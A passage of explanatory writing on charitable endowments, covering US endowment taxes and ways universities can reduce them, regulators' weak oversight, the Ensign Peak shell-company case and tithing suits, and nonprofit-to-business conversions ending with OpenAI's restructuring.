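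The effect on payouts was small, if there was one. In a report for Congress, *College and University Endowments*, Sherlock, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) found that the average payout rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.1 percent from 1998 to 2017, ending at 4.4 percent. The financial crisis began soon after the letter, so nobody can say what colleges would have paid out in calmer markets. Grassley and Representative Peter Welch also held a roundtable in 2008 on using endowments to make college more affordable, and Congress ordered a government study of endowments, which appeared in 2010, but colleges still had no required minimum payout.

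### The payout bills

Schwenk reported in *U.S. Senate Reviews Data On University Endowments* that senators were discussing a 5 percent minimum payout for universities while the committee read the colleges' answers, but that nobody had introduced a bill. Grassley supported the idea, but Congress never enacted it.

Baum (2025), in *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments*, explains why a minimum payout rule would be easy to evade. Suppose a university with a $1 billion endowment draws $40 million a year from it and must now draw $50 million. It can obey the rule without spending any more by using the extra $10 million for salaries that tuition used to pay and putting $10 million of tuition income into a new reserve. A foundation can't do this as easily because it has little income besides its investments.

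In 2016 Representative Tom Reed proposed that universities with more than $1 billion spend a quarter of their endowment earnings on grants to students. Those that failed would have paid a tax of 30 percent of their investment income, possibly rising to 100 percent, and lost the right to receive charitable gifts. A college could meet such a rule without lowering what students pay on average. In Baum's example, a smaller college has 2,000 students, charges $20,000, gives each student an average of $4,000 in aid, and earns $80 million from investments. Its aid comes to $8 million, or 10 percent of its earnings. If it raises both tuition and average aid by $6,000, aid rises to $20 million, a quarter of earnings, while students still pay an average of $16,000.

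### The 1.4 percent tax

In 2017 Congress chose a tax instead. It took 1.4 percent of the net investment income of private universities that had at least 500 tuition-paying students, more than half of them in the United States, and at least $500,000 per student in assets not used directly for education. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1529* (2026) quotes the Senate's explanation that some endowments had grown out of proportion to the university's teaching while tuition rose faster than inflation. Congress modelled the tax on the one that foundations pay, but did not require universities to make a minimum payout as foundations must.

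The phrase "tuition-paying" was apparently meant to protect Berea College in Kentucky, which has a large endowment and charges no tuition. It later became important to much richer institutions.

At the end of 2017, a Princeton spokesman expected the tax to affect roughly 35 institutions (Ollwerther, 2017, *University 'Very Disappointed' That Tax Legislation Retains Endowment Tax*). Baum reports that 56 universities paid about $380 million in 2023. The threshold had stayed at $500,000 per student while endowments grew, which probably explains most of the increase. The tax was too small to change much, since a university that earned $100 million from its investments paid $1.4 million, less than many endowments gain or lose on an ordinary day.

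### The 2025 law and two universities

Senator J. D. Vance proposed raising the rate to 35 percent, but Democrats blocked his bill. In May 2025 the House voted for rates of up to 21 percent, which would have cost Yale an extra $700 million a year, about 11 percent of its operating budget, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. The Senate reduced the top rate to 8 percent. The final law, signed that July, sets the rate by the university's endowment per student:

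- $500,000 to $750,000: 1.4 percent
- More than $750,000, up to $2 million: 4 percent
- More than $2 million: 8 percent

The law also raised the minimum enrollment for the tax from 500 to 3,000 tuition-paying students, which exempted dozens of small, rich colleges. For universities whose fiscal year ends on June 30, the new rates began on July 1, 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2025).

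Each rate applies to all of a university's investment income, whereas higher rates in an ordinary income tax apply only to income above a threshold. Suppose two hypothetical universities each have 10,000 students, well over 3,000 of whom pay tuition. Both have taxable investment income equal to 6 percent of their endowments, roughly what Harvard's tax estimate implies.

| | University A | University B |
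|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $19.9 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Endowment per student | $1.99 million | $2.01 million |
| Net investment income | $1,194 million | $1,206 million |
| Tax rate | 4% | 8% |
| Tax for the year | $47.8 million | $96.5 million |

University B is 1 percent richer but pays twice as much tax. A $150 million gift would push University A above the threshold and cost it about $48 million in extra tax every year it stayed there.

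Crossing the lowest threshold matters much less. Baum's *The Endowment Tax Serves No Clear Purpose* gives the example of Wesleyan University, which has about 3,200 students and an endowment of about $491,000 per student. If the endowment grew by 2 percent, Wesleyan could owe 1.4 percent of its investment income. If that income were again 6 percent of the endowment, the tax would be about $1.3 million.

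### Ways to owe less

If University B enrolled 50 more students, its endowment per student would fall to exactly $2 million and its tax rate to 4 percent. It would save about $48 million a year, or nearly $1 million for each additional student. Spending an extra $100 million from the endowment would lower the rate by the same amount, and the tax saving would cover about half of that spending in the first year.

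Neither step lowers the tax much for a university far from a threshold. If University A spent an extra $100 million, its investment income would fall by about $6 million a year and its tax by about $240,000. Harvard probably has about 24,000 full-time-equivalent students, judging by Baum's comparison with Princeton. With the $56.9 billion it held in June 2025, it would have needed about 4,000 more students to bring its endowment down to $2 million per student. After the next year's investment gains, the number needed would have risen to about 10,000.

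A university can also reduce the assets that count. The law excludes classrooms and other property used directly for education, so University B could put $100 million into a laboratory and reach the lower rate without spending anything more on students. Repaying debt with endowment money would also reduce the total, because the law counts a university's investments without subtracting what it owes.

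Steuerle, Baum and Manny's *The OBBBA Higher Education Endowment Tax Could Divert Colleges From Their Core* lists further ways to reduce the tax. A donor could keep a gift in a trust or donor-advised fund and send the university the income each year, so that the capital never counts as part of its endowment. Managers could favour companies that reinvest their profits over companies that pay dividends. The law lets the Treasury write rules against avoidance, but in June 2026 the New York State Bar Association's tax lawyers advised it to target specific abuses and hold off on a broad rule until it knew whether universities were abusing the law.

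The 3,000-student minimum creates a different incentive, which is to stay below 3,000 tuition-paying students. Under the regulations for the 2017 tax, a student counts as tuition-paying if she pays any tuition after scholarships from the university or the government, so a scholarship covering 90 percent of her tuition doesn't remove her from the count. The cheapest way to get below 3,000 is therefore to cover the remaining tuition of students who already pay very little. A college with 2,900 tuition-paying students also has a reason not to admit another hundred, even though growing would lower its endowment per student.

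### Why the tax does not reward spending

A business subtracts its costs before it pays tax on its profits, but a university can subtract only the cost of earning its investment income. It therefore pays the same tax whether it spends that income on scholarships or reinvests it. If two universities each receive $100 million in dividends and face the 8 percent rate, and one spends it all on students while the other saves it, each owes $8 million.

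The tax makes saving slightly less attractive over time. An investment that earns 8 percent a year keeps 7.36 percent after an 8 percent tax on the return, so a dollar left in the endowment for 25 years grows to about $5.90 instead of $6.85. That 14 percent loss gives trustees some reason to spend sooner. But trustees who accept the usual arguments for a permanent endowment might instead spend less to make up for the tax.

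For some investments the tax favours holding on, since a university owes nothing on a rise in value until it sells. If it sells shares for $100 million that it bought for $50 million, it owes $4 million. If it keeps them, or borrows against them to cover its expenses, it owes nothing that year. (For shares owned since before 2018, the gain runs from their value at the end of 2017 if that was higher than the purchase price.)

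The rate increase also gave universities a reason to sell before July 2026. A university moving from 1.4 to 8 percent would owe $1.4 million on a $100 million gain if it sold in June and $8 million if it sold in July. *Impact of the 2025 Reconciliation Act on Colleges and Universities* (2025), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, reported that many institutions were already trying to sell some of their holdings in private funds. A university can reinvest all the proceeds of such a sale rather than spend them.

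### What universities did in fiscal 2026

The year to June 2026 was the last under the old tax rate for most universities, and it was a very good year for investors. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026) summarizes Harvard's annual financial report, and Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, collected the results of several other universities.

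| University | Investment return | Endowment, 2026 | What the university reported about spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 27.1% | $68 billion | No increase in the endowment's contribution for 2027 |
| Stanford | 31.7% | $61.5 billion (all pooled investments) | Over $2.2 billion for the 2027 budget, about a fifth of the total |
| Yale | 26.3% | $53.3 billion | The higher tax will reduce the benefit of the return |
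| Princeton | 23.7% | $42.3 billion | Still expects lower returns in future, after months of budget cuts |

Harvard's endowment grew by $11.1 billion to $68 billion in a year when the university cut its wage bill by $104 million. Distributions from the endowment provided about $2.7 billion, or 39 percent of Harvard's revenue, and equaled 4.7 percent of the endowment's value at the start of the year. Administrators said they were holding the 2027 distribution flat to pay an estimated $300 million in tax. The payout rate will therefore fall to 3.9 percent, or about 4.3 percent if the tax is included, just after one of the university's best investment years.

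Harvard's finance officers explained that the university smooths its distributions so that they don't rise and fall with the markets. Smoothing explains a small increase after a large gain better than it explains no increase. The tax equals about 11 percent of the distribution, so paying it could use up a considerable increase in the distribution. Donors have also restricted 80 percent of Harvard's roughly 15,000 endowment funds, and most of the rest belongs to particular schools, which limits how quickly the university can move money to a department in trouble.

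Harvard also recorded a tax liability of $1.9 billion, mostly for gains it has not yet realized. At 8 percent, that implies somewhat less than $24 billion in unrealized gains, on which Harvard will pay tax only when it sells the assets.

The credit rating agency S&P Global found in September 2026 that more colleges were drawing heavily on their endowments as tuition income fell. It described these colleges as exceptions because most had focused on "building their endowments and preserving resources amid uncertainty", according to Higher Ed Dive. Washington University in St. Louis expects to pay out more from its endowment, but not until fiscal 2028. The endowment returned 37.3 percent and grew to $17.7 billion in a year when the university made layoffs.

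### Princeton and the case for the tax

Princeton may avoid the tax by giving its students more financial aid. In August 2025 it announced free tuition for most undergraduates from families earning up to $250,000, which would raise its spending on aid from $283 million to $327 million. Connell (2025), in *Will Princeton Avoid Endowment Tax by Increasing Financial Aid?*, reports that nearly half of its 5,700 undergraduates already received enough aid to cover full tuition, and 88 percent of its 3,280 graduate students were fully funded doctoral students. That leaves about 3,250 students who paid some tuition, just above the minimum of 3,000 for the tax to apply. In July, a student journalist had written that Princeton could get below the minimum by expanding aid for about 850 undergraduates, which suggests a higher starting count. The timing also helped, because the tax depends on the previous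 year's student count and the new aid began the year before the higher rates.

In June 2026 James Murphy and Ryan Cieslikowski, who campaign for wider access to elite colleges, wrote about Princeton in a New York Times essay, *A Bold Idea to Open Up Elite Colleges* (excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, 2026). They argued that Congress had accidentally given Princeton a reason to admit and support more working-class and middle-class students. Spending $44 million more on aid could save the university over $200 million a year in tax. The students gain even if Princeton acted only in its own interest, and it will have to keep enrolling such students to stay exempt.

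It is uncertain whether Princeton has escaped the tax. The essay relies on a report that the head of Princeton's investment company told a private meeting in January 2026 that the university expected to stop paying it. WHYY's *Princeton’s president says university will tighten budget because of endowment outlook*, citing the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports instead that the rate will rise to 8 percent for 2026–27. Princeton declined to discuss the question with Connell.

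Princeton was also expanding aid before Congress set the 3,000-student minimum. In 2018, it charged no tuition to families earning less than $160,000, and nothing to those earning less than $65,000 (Princeton University, 2018). It raised the limit for paying nothing to $100,000 in 2022, and by July 2026 most families earning up to $150,000 paid nothing (Princeton University, 2026). The tax may explain the size and timing of the latest increase, but it probably doesn't explain the whole policy.

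Few other universities in the top bracket could copy Princeton. Harvard had no prospect of escaping the tax because it is much larger and its many professional students pay tuition, but it still made tuition free for undergraduates from families earning less than $200,000. The Nation (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of Yale's students signed a petition against cuts that the university had attributed to the coming tax. The students said the cuts fell on those receiving aid. According to Ithaka S+R's *Policies to Improve the Effect of the Endowment Tax on the Public*, 18.9 percent of Harvard's endowment spending goes to financial aid. If Harvard took the $300 million from every use in proportion, it would cut aid by about $57 million a year, more than Princeton added.

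More broadly, Baum objects that Congress never said what the tax is for, so nobody can judge whether it works. She thinks direct subsidies to poorer students and their colleges would do more to help those students, if that is the goal. The tax was also expected to raise little money. Connell cites the official estimate that it would raise $761 million more over ten years than the old tax. That estimate looks low, since Harvard alone expects to pay about $250 million a year more than it would at 1.4 percent. The forecasters may have expected lower returns or more avoidance.

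Murphy and Cieslikowski would tax every college with an endowment of more than $500,000 per student, whatever its size, and lower the rate as the college admitted more students from the poorer 80 percent of households and gave them enough aid to avoid debt. Colleges would have to change whom they admit to meet that test, and could not do so simply by raising tuition and aid together, as they could under Reed's bill. Their endowments could still grow without limit under this proposal.

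## Charity regulators and the case of Ensign Peak Advisors

A payout minimum or a tax gives a charity a figure to meet. Most of its managers' other duties are general, such as acting prudently and keeping to the charity's purpose, and have little effect unless somebody can take the managers to court. Few people can, and the officials with that power have small staffs and mostly look for theft and dishonest fundraising. They said little about the savings of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose investment arm, Ensign Peak Advisors, hid the size of its share portfolio for almost twenty years.

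### Who may sue a charity

Shareholders who think that directors are wasting a company's money can sue on the company's behalf. A charity has no shareholders, and American courts have generally refused to let donors or beneficiaries sue instead. In the traditional view, donors give up their claim to the money when they donate it. Beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too hard to identify. If a soup kitchen invests $100,000 that it could have spent on meals, some people go without, but none of them can show that they would have received one of those meals. Courts also want to spare charities the cost of defending themselves against everyone who disagrees with them.

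Donors and beneficiaries generally cannot sue a charity, so the state's attorney general sues on the public's behalf. Courts make some exceptions, such as for a small, identifiable group of residents whose retirement home the trustees want to close. The Robertsons could sue Princeton because family members sat on the board of the foundation that held their gift. Some states have given donors a right to sue, and Galle linked this change to lower overhead and lower executive pay at private foundations.

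Donors who say that a charity lied to them have a better chance, because someone who gives money because of a lie has been personally injured. But the First Amendment gives religious charities an extra defence by limiting how far courts can involve themselves in a church's affairs. CBS News' *Former Gateway Church members seek to revive dismissed donations lawsuit* describes a recent Texas case in which donors said that Gateway Church had given less than it promised to the ministries it supports, and that its pastor had promised people their money back. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit, finding that federal courts could not weigh in on how churches spend donations. The donors have appealed.

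### State attorneys general

An attorney general typically has broad authority over all charitable property in the state and over the trustees who look after it. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the state and territorial offices that do this work, using data from 2013 and 2014. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. The country had roughly a million registered charities at the time, or nearly 3,000 for each official. The staff were spread very unevenly across the jurisdictions.

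| Full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

More than half of the jurisdictions had fewer than three people, and almost a third had less than one full-time post. A later analysis by the Urban Institute, a research organization that helped run the survey, found that staffing was related to how much outreach and enforcement an office did. These figures are more than ten years old, and some offices may have grown since.

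Fundraising abuses were the most common subject of enforcement, reported by 62 percent of offices, while 36 percent reported cases about governance. Nearly all the offices wrote letters to charities, and most reached settlements. Lott and colleagues did not try to measure how often each office acted, so a state that fined one charity in five years counts the same in these percentages as one that fined fifty.

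The reporting rules also focus on transactions rather than savings. Charities most often have to report mergers, voluntary closures and sales of assets to an attorney general, who also reviews plans to turn a nonprofit into a business. A charity that keeps its surplus does none of these things. Charities must register in 60 percent of the jurisdictions, and 22 states require audited accounts from charities above a certain size, so officials could often look up how much a charity holds. But they would have no legal limit to compare it with, and an office with one part-time lawyer will probably use that lawyer's time to pursue fundraisers who keep donations for themselves.

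### The Internal Revenue Service

The IRS can act against a tax-exempt charity anywhere in the country. Its heaviest penalty is revoking the exemption, which also hurts the people the charity serves. Since 1996 it has had a narrower penalty, a tax on insiders who take too much. A trustee overpaid by $400,000 must return the money and pay a 25 percent tax, or $100,000. If she doesn't return the money, she owes a 200 percent tax.

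No similar penalty exists for saving too much, except at private foundations. The closest equivalent is a 1964 ruling in which the IRS asked whether a charity's work was commensurate with its financial resources. A charity that held a fortune and did almost nothing could fail that test, but the IRS never set a numerical threshold, so the test is hard to use against a large organization with real programs.

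Churches face less oversight than other charities. Most charities must file an annual return that anyone can read, but churches and their closely related organizations don't have to. By law, the IRS can open an inquiry into a church's taxes only if a senior Treasury official has reasonable grounds, recorded in writing. Even for ordinary charities, the IRS examines well under 1 percent of returns in a typical year, and it lost many of its staff in the 2025 cuts.

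In large cases, the IRS can pay whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of the money it collects because of their information. They are therefore among the few outsiders who can profit from reporting a charity, but only if the charity owes tax, so they earn nothing for reporting a large and lawful reserve.

### Weak oversight and saving

In *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, Fisman and Hubbard (2005) found that charities in American states with weak oversight put a smaller share of donations into their endowments than charities in states with stronger oversight. Managers' pay also followed donations more closely in the states with weak oversight.

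Their explanation is that donors adjust. In the model, a manager can divert part of a reserve to her own ends, which might mean nicer offices or an easier job as well as theft. Each extra dollar she diverts is more trouble to get away with, and stronger oversight makes the trouble grow faster. She therefore diverts

share of the reserve = (1 − value she puts on a dollar of the charity's work) ÷ strength of oversight.

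Suppose that a soup kitchen's manager values another dollar's worth of meals at 60 cents. With oversight at a strength of 1, she diverts 40 percent of the reserve. With oversight at 4, she diverts 10 percent. (In the full model the 60 cents would itself change a little as she took more.)

A donor who foresees this knows that a dollar saved for next year will buy only 60 cents' worth of meals in the first case, where oversight is weak, and 90 cents' worth in the second. She wants the kitchen to save only if next year's meals matter at least 1.67 times as much as this year's in the first case, or 1.11 times as much in the second. Where oversight is weak, she gives less and tells the kitchen to spend most of it now. The kitchen then has little to fall back on when donations dry up.

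The detailed results come from an early draft of the article, Fisman and Hubbard's *Endowments, Governance, and the Nonprofit Form*, and may differ from the published ones. The draft uses the same count of eight legal powers as their 2003 comparison of states, but it follows each charity from year to year, so lasting differences between charities can't produce the result. The clearest figures are for charities that received at least a tenth of their revenue from gifts.

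| When a charity's gifts double | State with none of the eight powers | State with all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the highest-paid officer | 3 percent higher | No change |
| Growth of the endowment that year | 0.8 points faster | 1.8 points faster |

The average highest-paid officer in the sample earned about $173,000, so the first row amounts to about $5,300 a year. For a charity with a $10 million endowment, the second row is the difference between saving about $76,000 more and about $180,000 more.

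These effects are small and disappear when the sample includes charities that receive few gifts, such as most hospitals. Pay that rises with donations could also be a fair reward for raising money. Fisman and Hubbard reply that they see no reason why such rewards should be larger in states with weak attorneys general. That is reasonable, but California, which has all eight powers, and Alabama, which has none, differ in many other ways that could affect how boards set pay. The count of powers also leaves out staffing, and an attorney general with every power but only one half-time lawyer may deter nobody.

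If the finding is right, lax regulators are not the main reason some charities are so rich, since charities under weak oversight tend to save less. It also means that better enforcement might lead to larger endowments, because donors would trust charities with more money, and a soup kitchen would often benefit from a larger endowment.

Donors can restrain saving in this way only while a charity still needs their gifts, and only if they know roughly how much it has.

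### The Bishop Estate

Hawaii's attorney general had only two of the eight powers, yet the state's most famous charity case ended with the removal of all five trustees of the Bishop Estate. The estate exists to fund the Kamehameha Schools, which educate Native Hawaiian children. The trustees had used its money for their own purposes and paid themselves close to a million dollars a year each.

Officials could have acted much earlier, because the trustees had to submit accounts to a court every year. But the justices of the state's Supreme Court chose the trustees, and the trustees had friends among the politicians who might have investigated them. The pupils and their parents could not realistically challenge the estate. In August 1997 a Honolulu newspaper published a long essay by five respected local figures, including a federal judge, that set out the case against the trustees. The governor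 then told the attorney general to investigate, and the IRS threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. All five trustees had left by the end of 1999.

The enforcement worked, in that the schools kept the money and the trustees lost control of it. The evidence, such as a trustee's pay of a million dollars, was also easy for readers to judge for themselves. But the attorney general, Margery Bronster, lost her job over the investigation when the state senate refused to confirm her for a second term. Another attorney general might reasonably conclude that a rich charity is a bad target, particularly if the only complaint is that it saves too much.

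### Ensign Peak and its thirteen companies

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, asks members to donate a tenth of their income, known as tithing. In 1997 it created Ensign Peak to invest its reserves, including surplus tithing. Ensign Peak is a nonprofit corporation with no shareholders or members. Its board consists of senior church officials and its managing director, whom the church's highest leaders appoint. It doesn't charge the church management fees, so it lacks the motive that outside advisers have for keeping a fund large.

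David Nielsen, whom The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes as a former senior portfolio manager at the fund, reported it to the IRS in 2019. His complaint, which included a claim that the fund had reached about $100 billion, became national news that December. The church has not published a total. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reported that the fund held about $37.8 billion in listed shares and similar securities at the end of 2019. That figure leaves out property and most bonds, so it doesn't contradict the $100 billion claim.

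The larger figure is at least arithmetically plausible. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023), the fund began with about $7 billion. At 8 percent a year, roughly what American shares earned, that would have grown to about $38 billion in 22 years. Adding $1 billion of surplus tithing a year, an amount assumed only for this example, brings the total to about $94 billion if the church withdrew nothing.

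Anyone who manages at least $100 million in listed securities must report them to the SEC every quarter on a public form. Ensign Peak's managers knew this by 1998 and told the church's leaders. The SEC found that the church worried about "negative consequences in light of the size" of the portfolio if people could link it to the church, so its leaders approved a plan to file the forms under other names.

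Ensign Peak first filed under the name of a company with an address in Glendale, California, where the company did no business. In 2005 the church noticed that a public directory listed the person signing the forms as a church employee, so Ensign Peak set up a second company in Delaware. By 2011 the second company's filings were so large that they might attract attention, so Ensign Peak made a copy of the company. It made more copies after an outsider seemed to have connected the companies to the church in 2015. It ended up with thirteen companies, twelve of them nearly identical, with addresses around the country and phone numbers that went straight to voicemail.

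Each clone company had a "business manager" whose only job was to sign the forms. Ensign Peak picked people with common names and little presence on social media, many of them church employees, and usually sent them only the signature page. The managers certified that their companies controlled the investments, although Ensign Peak controlled all of the investments itself. The church's auditors warned in 2014 and 2017 that the SEC might object. In 2018 a website linked the companies to the church, and two of the business managers resigned because of what they had been asked to do. Ensign Peak replaced them and continued the practice.

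In February 2020, about two months after Nielsen's complaint became news, Ensign Peak filed a single form in its own name. Three years later, it agreed to pay a $4 million penalty and the church agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the findings. At a return of 5 percent a year, shares worth $37.8 billion would earn the combined $5 million in about a day.

### What the church broke and what it did not

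The SEC found that Ensign Peak broke the law by not filing in its own name and by misstating who controlled the shares, and that the church caused it to do so. Ensign Peak could have owned the same portfolio without breaking these rules if it had filed one accurate form every quarter. The SEC's rules exist to inform investors, and its order does not address whether a church should hold so much.

In *Church Issues Statement on SEC Settlement* (2023), The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints said its leaders had relied on legal advice about how to comply while keeping the portfolio private. It said it believed the separate companies had reported every security they needed to, and that it had changed its approach after the SEC first raised concerns in June 2019. It also said it regretted "mistakes made". Legal advice may explain why the leaders thought separate companies could file, but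 it explains less well why Ensign Peak told one business manager to delete every voicemail that didn't come from a regulator.

The church said that it keeps diversified reserves to prepare for the near and distant future and invests all of them solely to support its mission. It has more than 16 million members in 160 countries, so $37.8 billion comes to about $2,400 a member. A church can use a reserve as sensibly as a university can, particularly if many of its congregations are too poor to pay for their own buildings. But the church doesn't publish worldwide accounts, so outsiders can't work out how many years of expenses the fund would cover, which they would need to know to estimate any excess.

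No court or agency has publicly found the accumulation unlawful. The 5 percent rule does not apply to churches. If it did, the church would have to distribute about $3 billion a year on its listed shares alone, which were worth $60.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Semerad 2026, *LDS Church has billions of reasons to root for Jensen Huang’s Nvidia*). The IRS generally may not disclose what it does with a complaint about a particular taxpayer, so the public doesn't know what happened to Nielsen's complaint. By Fisman and Hubbard's count, Utah's attorney general had one of the eight powers.

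The secrecy matters more to the question of hoarding than the penalty does. If the "negative consequences" that the church feared included members giving less, the shell companies removed the one restraint on saving that Fisman and Hubbard found to work. The order doesn't specify those consequences. Members have been able to look up the shares since 2020. The portfolio has grown by more than half since then, but that is poor evidence that they don't mind the saving, because almost $25 billion of the portfolio is in companies connected with artificial intelligence, whose share prices have risen a great deal.

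### The tithe-payers' lawsuits

Donors could not sue the church simply for saving, so they sued it for fraud. James Huntsman, a former member, sued to recover the millions he had given. He argued that the church had spent tithing on commercial projects after saying it wouldn't, and his main example was City Creek, a shopping development in Salt Lake City. In *Huntsman v. Corporation of the President* (2025), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a judgment for the church.

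*Church wins unanimous federal ruling in tithing case appeal* (2026), from the church-owned broadcaster KSL, quotes the court's reasoning that no reasonable juror could find that the church had misrepresented the source of the money. The church had said that it would pay for the project partly from earnings on its invested reserves. At least for the purpose of this promise, a tithe was therefore different from the income earned by investing it. On that view, the longer a charity invests a gift, the more of the resulting money is not covered by what it told the donor.

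In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Utah, rejected a federal racketeering claim by three former members, who alleged fraud in the church's account of its own history and in its use of tithes. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of RICO Suit Against LDS Church* (2025), the court held that it could not judge the religious history, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged fraud about tithes caused their losses. The plaintiffs took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court (2026). In April 2026 the Tribune reported that the Supreme Court had rejected a major tithing case, presumably this one.

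The last group, nine people in four lawsuits that began in October 2023, came closest to the question of accumulation. They said the church had concealed what it did with their donations and had enriched itself by keeping them. They had three years to sue from when they should have discovered the alleged fraud, and in August 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026) agreed with a lower court that they were too late. LAW.co's *In re* (2026), a summary of the ruling, says reasonable diligence would have led them to their claims by October 2020, because newspapers across the country had covered Nielsen's complaint.

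The SEC did not publish its account of the shell companies until February 2023, so a donor who waited for an official finding had about eight months left to sue. Semerad (2026), in *Court dismisses another LDS tithing case*, reports that the decision ends the prospect of further suits based on Nielsen's allegations. Because the plaintiffs sued too late, the judges did not have to decide whether the church had misled its members about the reserve.

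## When a nonprofit becomes a business and who receives the assets

A charity can hold a large reserve for a century without anyone deciding whose money it is, but someone must decide when the charity becomes a business, because shareholders will own whatever it leaves in the new company. If a nonprofit hospital worth $200 million could convert into a company and issue the shares to its managers, they would receive everything that patients, donors and tax exemptions had paid for. The non-distribution constraint would then give donors little protection.

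### Why charitable assets stay charitable

American law requires the value of a nonprofit's assets to remain in charity. A nonprofit may sell its hospital, but it must get a fair price and use the proceeds for charitable purposes. To qualify for tax exemption, a charity must also commit to putting its assets to charitable use if it closes.

When a nonprofit becomes a business, the purpose of its assets can be harder to preserve than their value. A charity that has sold its hospital can no longer spend a donor's gift on that hospital's wards. Courts deal with this through a doctrine called cy pres, Norman French for "as near as possible". If a donor left money in 1940 to buy iron lungs for polio patients, a court could now let the hospital buy other breathing equipment. In a conversion, the same reasoning usually sends the sale price to a foundation that pays for health care in the same area.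 States differ on how far this reasoning applies to money the nonprofit earned itself. Some courts treat a charity as a trustee of everything it owns, while others let the board amend the charter and choose a new charitable purpose.

State attorneys general enforce these rules. A charity usually has to notify them before it converts, so they can examine the price in advance.

### A conversion step by step

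The nonprofit's board first needs a valuation. An appraiser can estimate the hospital's future cash flow, compare it with hospitals that have sold recently, or add up the value of its buildings and equipment. Suppose the appraiser values the hospital at $200 million, it sells for that price, and it owes $60 million. After repaying the debt, the nonprofit has $140 million. If the appraisal and sale price were $150 million, the nonprofit would have only $90 million. Because the debt stays the same, underpricing the hospital by 25 percent costs the charity about 36 percent of what it should receive.

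The buyer pays the charity in cash or in shares of the new company. Cash has a known value, but the charity misses any later gain if the price was too low. Shares let the charity benefit from later growth, but their value depends on one company's performance.

The proceeds from selling a nonprofit hospital go to a foundation, which is often new. Former hospital trustees often sit on its board. They know the area, but they also approved the sale, so they have little reason to complain later that the price was low or that the buyer has stopped treating poor patients. The hospital's managers may have a more direct conflict of interest if they negotiate the price while expecting jobs or shares from the buyer.

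### Hospitals and health insurers

In 1985 the Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, sold itself to the Hospital Corporation of America for $265 million. The sale left about $200 million for what became the Kansas Health Foundation. That same year, the sale of a Denver hospital group endowed the Colorado Trust with $191 million.

Conversions of health plans raised more suspicion because the plans' managers were often the buyers. Health Net, a California plan, converted in 1992 and paid about $300 million to endow the California Wellness Foundation. Its managers bought a fifth of the new company for about $1.5 million, and four years later their shares were worth roughly $300 million. The shares were probably cheap partly because the company had borrowed heavily to pay the foundation. Still, the managers risked little of their own money and gained about as much as the foundation's original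 endowment.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million. Because it remained a nonprofit and kept the other shares, it argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity. After consumer groups and legislators objected, state regulators insisted on a charitable settlement. Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, and more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

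Some Blue Cross plans in other states claimed they had never been charities, since they sold insurance and, after a 1986 change in the law, paid federal income tax. How much the public received therefore depended on state law and how hard officials pressed. By the late 1990s about half the states had passed laws for reviewing hospital conversions. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the sale of CareFirst, the regional Blue Cross insurer, for about $1.4 billion, partly because of the bonuses its executives stood to receive.

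### What the new foundations did with the money

There seems to be no good study comparing the grants of conversion foundations with the charity their predecessors provided, but a rough comparison is possible for the hospital in the example. At 5 percent a year, its foundation would pay out $7 million from its $140 million. If the hospital had annual expenses of $250 million and gave charity care at the 2018 nonprofit average of $2.30 per $100 of expenses, it had been providing about $5.8 million a year. The grants are a gain for the public only if the new owner continues to treat poor patients. Even then, they might not make up for a psychiatric ward that the new owner closes because it loses money.

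Many of these foundations must meet the 5 percent rule, but others count as public charities and have no minimum payout. In either case, the money moves from one ownerless organization to another. By the end of the 2000s, around 200 conversion foundations held more than $20 billion in total. The California Endowment has made grants for thirty years and still holds more than $3 billion. Conversion therefore seems to speed up spending somewhat without ending the accumulation.

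### How OpenAI became a nonprofit with a business inside it

The largest case so far is OpenAI, an AI company that began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. According to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own any profits beyond the caps.

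In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who opposed the plan, compares the proposal with the old structure and the final one.

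| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and can veto decisions on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, as reported in 2023 | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, or about $130 billion |
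| Profits above the caps | All | None | None, but a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

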